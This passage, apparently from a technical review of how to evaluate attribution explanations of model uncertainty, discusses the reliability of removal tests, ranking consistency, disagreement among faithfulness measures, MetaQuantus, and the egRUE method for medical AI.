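| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Method A is best and C is worst on every input, so the ranking consistency is 1. But A's best score is on input 1 and B's is on input 3, and the average rank correlation between the methods' columns is −0.33. A tester can still trust this ranking when choosing a method, despite the negative correlation.

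The table below shows the results of both checks in the real study.

| Score | Agreement between methods, Wine Quality | Agreement, MNIST | Ranking consistency, Wine Quality | Ranking consistency, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal area | 0.821 | 0.036 | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Complexity | 0.279 | 0.656 | 0.766 | 0.553 |
| Repeatability, rank | 0.168 | 0.647 | 0.762 | 0.527 |
| Repeatability, cosine | 0.076 | 0.213 | 0.646 | 0.328 |
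| Relative input stability | 0.074 | 0.399 | 0.136 | 0.280 |
| Relative rank improvement | 0.293 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.025 |
| Conveyance similarity, rank | 0.064 | 0.410 | 0.862 | 0.847 |
| Conveyance similarity, cosine | 0.021 | 0.048 | 0.787 | 0.787 |

The removal test is among the most reliable scores on the wine data but among the least reliable on MNIST. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the area across inputs was about 1.2 times its mean. With 500 inputs, the 95 percent interval for a difference between two methods is therefore roughly ±0.11. Comparing the methods input by input hardly narrows this interval, because their areas are almost uncorrelated. With dropout, the four methods' average areas on MNIST differ by at most 0.004, which is too little to rank them.

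On the wine data, the standard deviation was only about 0.17 times the mean, and the high agreement makes paired comparisons effective. The same rough calculation gives a paired interval of about ±0.01. The 0.1 gap between LRP and sampled Shapley values is far larger than that, while the 0.004 gap between LRP and integrated gradients is well within it. Both calculations treat the inputs as independent and ignore differences between the five trained networks.

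Tomsett and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently methods were ranked across images. Alpha is 1 when every image produces the same ranking and about 0 when the rankings are random. With the edge detector excluded and pixels removed in order of relevance, the highest value was 0.37 with mean replacement and 0.13 with random colours. Researchers often consider a measure unreliable below 0.65, and both values are well under that. A method that ranks best on average may therefore rank poorly on an individual image.

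When they included the edge detector, the two values rose to 0.48 and 0.22, although the test itself had not changed. The detector finished near the bottom on most images, which made the rankings look more consistent. LIME and sampled Shapley values may have raised the ranking consistency for wine, 0.845, in the same way. Testers should therefore calculate ranking consistency with and without the control explanations.

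### What low agreement can mean

Low agreement between methods does not prove a test is bad. If integrated gradients work well on one group of inputs and LRP on another, a perfect test would give them uncorrelated scores. Different methods often produce different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5.

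High agreement does not prove quality either. The 0.821 for wine is an average over all pairs of methods, most of which include an unsuitable method (sampled Shapley values or LIME). Even if all the other pairs agreed perfectly, these pairs would have to average above 0.7. So an almost random ranking gets good and bad areas on much the same inputs as LRP does, which suggests that the input determines most of the score. As with the areas above 1, a likely cause is inputs that start with little uncertainty.

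Correlations between different tests are also ambiguous. Schiller and colleagues found correlations between −0.106 and 0.087 for the two conveyance measures on the wine data, and again near zero on MNIST. They conclude that the measures capture different, complementary aspects of conveyance, but two measures that consisted mostly of noise would also be uncorrelated. Another reason to expect a low correlation on the wine data is that relative rank improvement is almost at its maximum for three of the five methods, so it has little room to vary.

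When two measures of faithfulness correlate weakly, a tester can check whether noise could be the cause by repeating each measurement on the same explanations with new random changes. If repeats of one measure correlate at $r_1$ and repeats of the other at $r_2$, noise alone limits the correlation between the measures to about $\sqrt{r_1r_2}$. With repeat correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, the limit is 0.85, so a correlation near zero would show that the measures capture different things. With 0.1 and 0.2, the limit is 0.14, so a correlation near zero would be uninformative.

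Tests can disagree even without noise. In the earlier example with two linear models, every value was exact, but the diagonal order was best for removal and the marginal order was best for insertion. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, explain why this happens. They reconstructed eight tests of explanations of predictions from three components: the altered inputs to compare, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and the rule for combining the results. They argue that the tests mostly share one idea of faithfulness but check different interpretations of the explanation. For example, a list of important features might mean that the prediction depends on those features, or that those features are enough to produce it.

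On this view, more precise measurement cannot settle such a disagreement, and the tester has to choose the claim that matters for the intended use. The tester also has to choose the replacement value with that use in mind, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that the ranking of methods in removal and insertion tests depends heavily on it. Tomsett and colleagues' results are consistent both with noise and with the tests checking different claims. Scores from removing the most relevant pixels first and scores from removing the least relevant first had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP, but only 0.16 for LRP-like deep Taylor maps. Even changing only the replacement, from the mean to random colours, reduced the agreement to between 0.57 and 0.77.

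In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) propose MetaQuantus, a framework that checks a fidelity test by making minor and disruptive changes to the input or the model, without comparing methods or tests with each other. Minor changes leave the prediction the same and should leave the fidelity scores nearly the same; otherwise the scores are too noisy. Disruptive changes should clearly alter the scores, and if they don't, the scores are insensitive. To apply this to uncertainty, the tester would define a minor change as one that leaves $u(x)$ almost the same, because a change to the input can double the entropy without changing the predicted class.

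### Limits of the evidence and later work

Schiller and colleagues present their experiments as an illustration of how to use the measures, not as a basis for general conclusions about them. They used two datasets and small networks, and tested only the covariance method. Conveyance similarity is specific to that method and may not transfer to others. They also did not systematically vary settings such as the replacement values and the size of the changes. They mainly recommend using several measures, and they call for new tests of correctness designed for uncertainty attributions.

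No replication of the study, or published reply to it, seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One later paper on explaining uncertainty still uses the retraining test. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, introduced a method called egRUE, in which a network tries to reconstruct its own input. The uncertainty is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors,

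$$\sum_j\omega_j\,|x_j-\hat x_j|,$$

where $\hat x_j$ is the reconstructed value of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the feature's share of the importance for the prediction. Each term of the sum is that feature's uncertainty score. For a patient whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer, the total was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the entry "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no entry was not enough and that the model needed to know how much the patient smoked.

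The scores describe this uncertainty estimate exactly, because they add up to it. Wang, Duell and colleagues also removed the top-ranked features and retrained the model, and report that egRUE's explanations did better than those from an unweighted version of the sum. This test also needs an explanation of the prediction as a control. The weights $\omega_j$ favour features that matter for the prediction, and removing such features should harm a retrained model whether or not they caused any uncertainty. If a ranking by $\omega_j$ alone did as well, we could learn nothing about uncertainty from the result.
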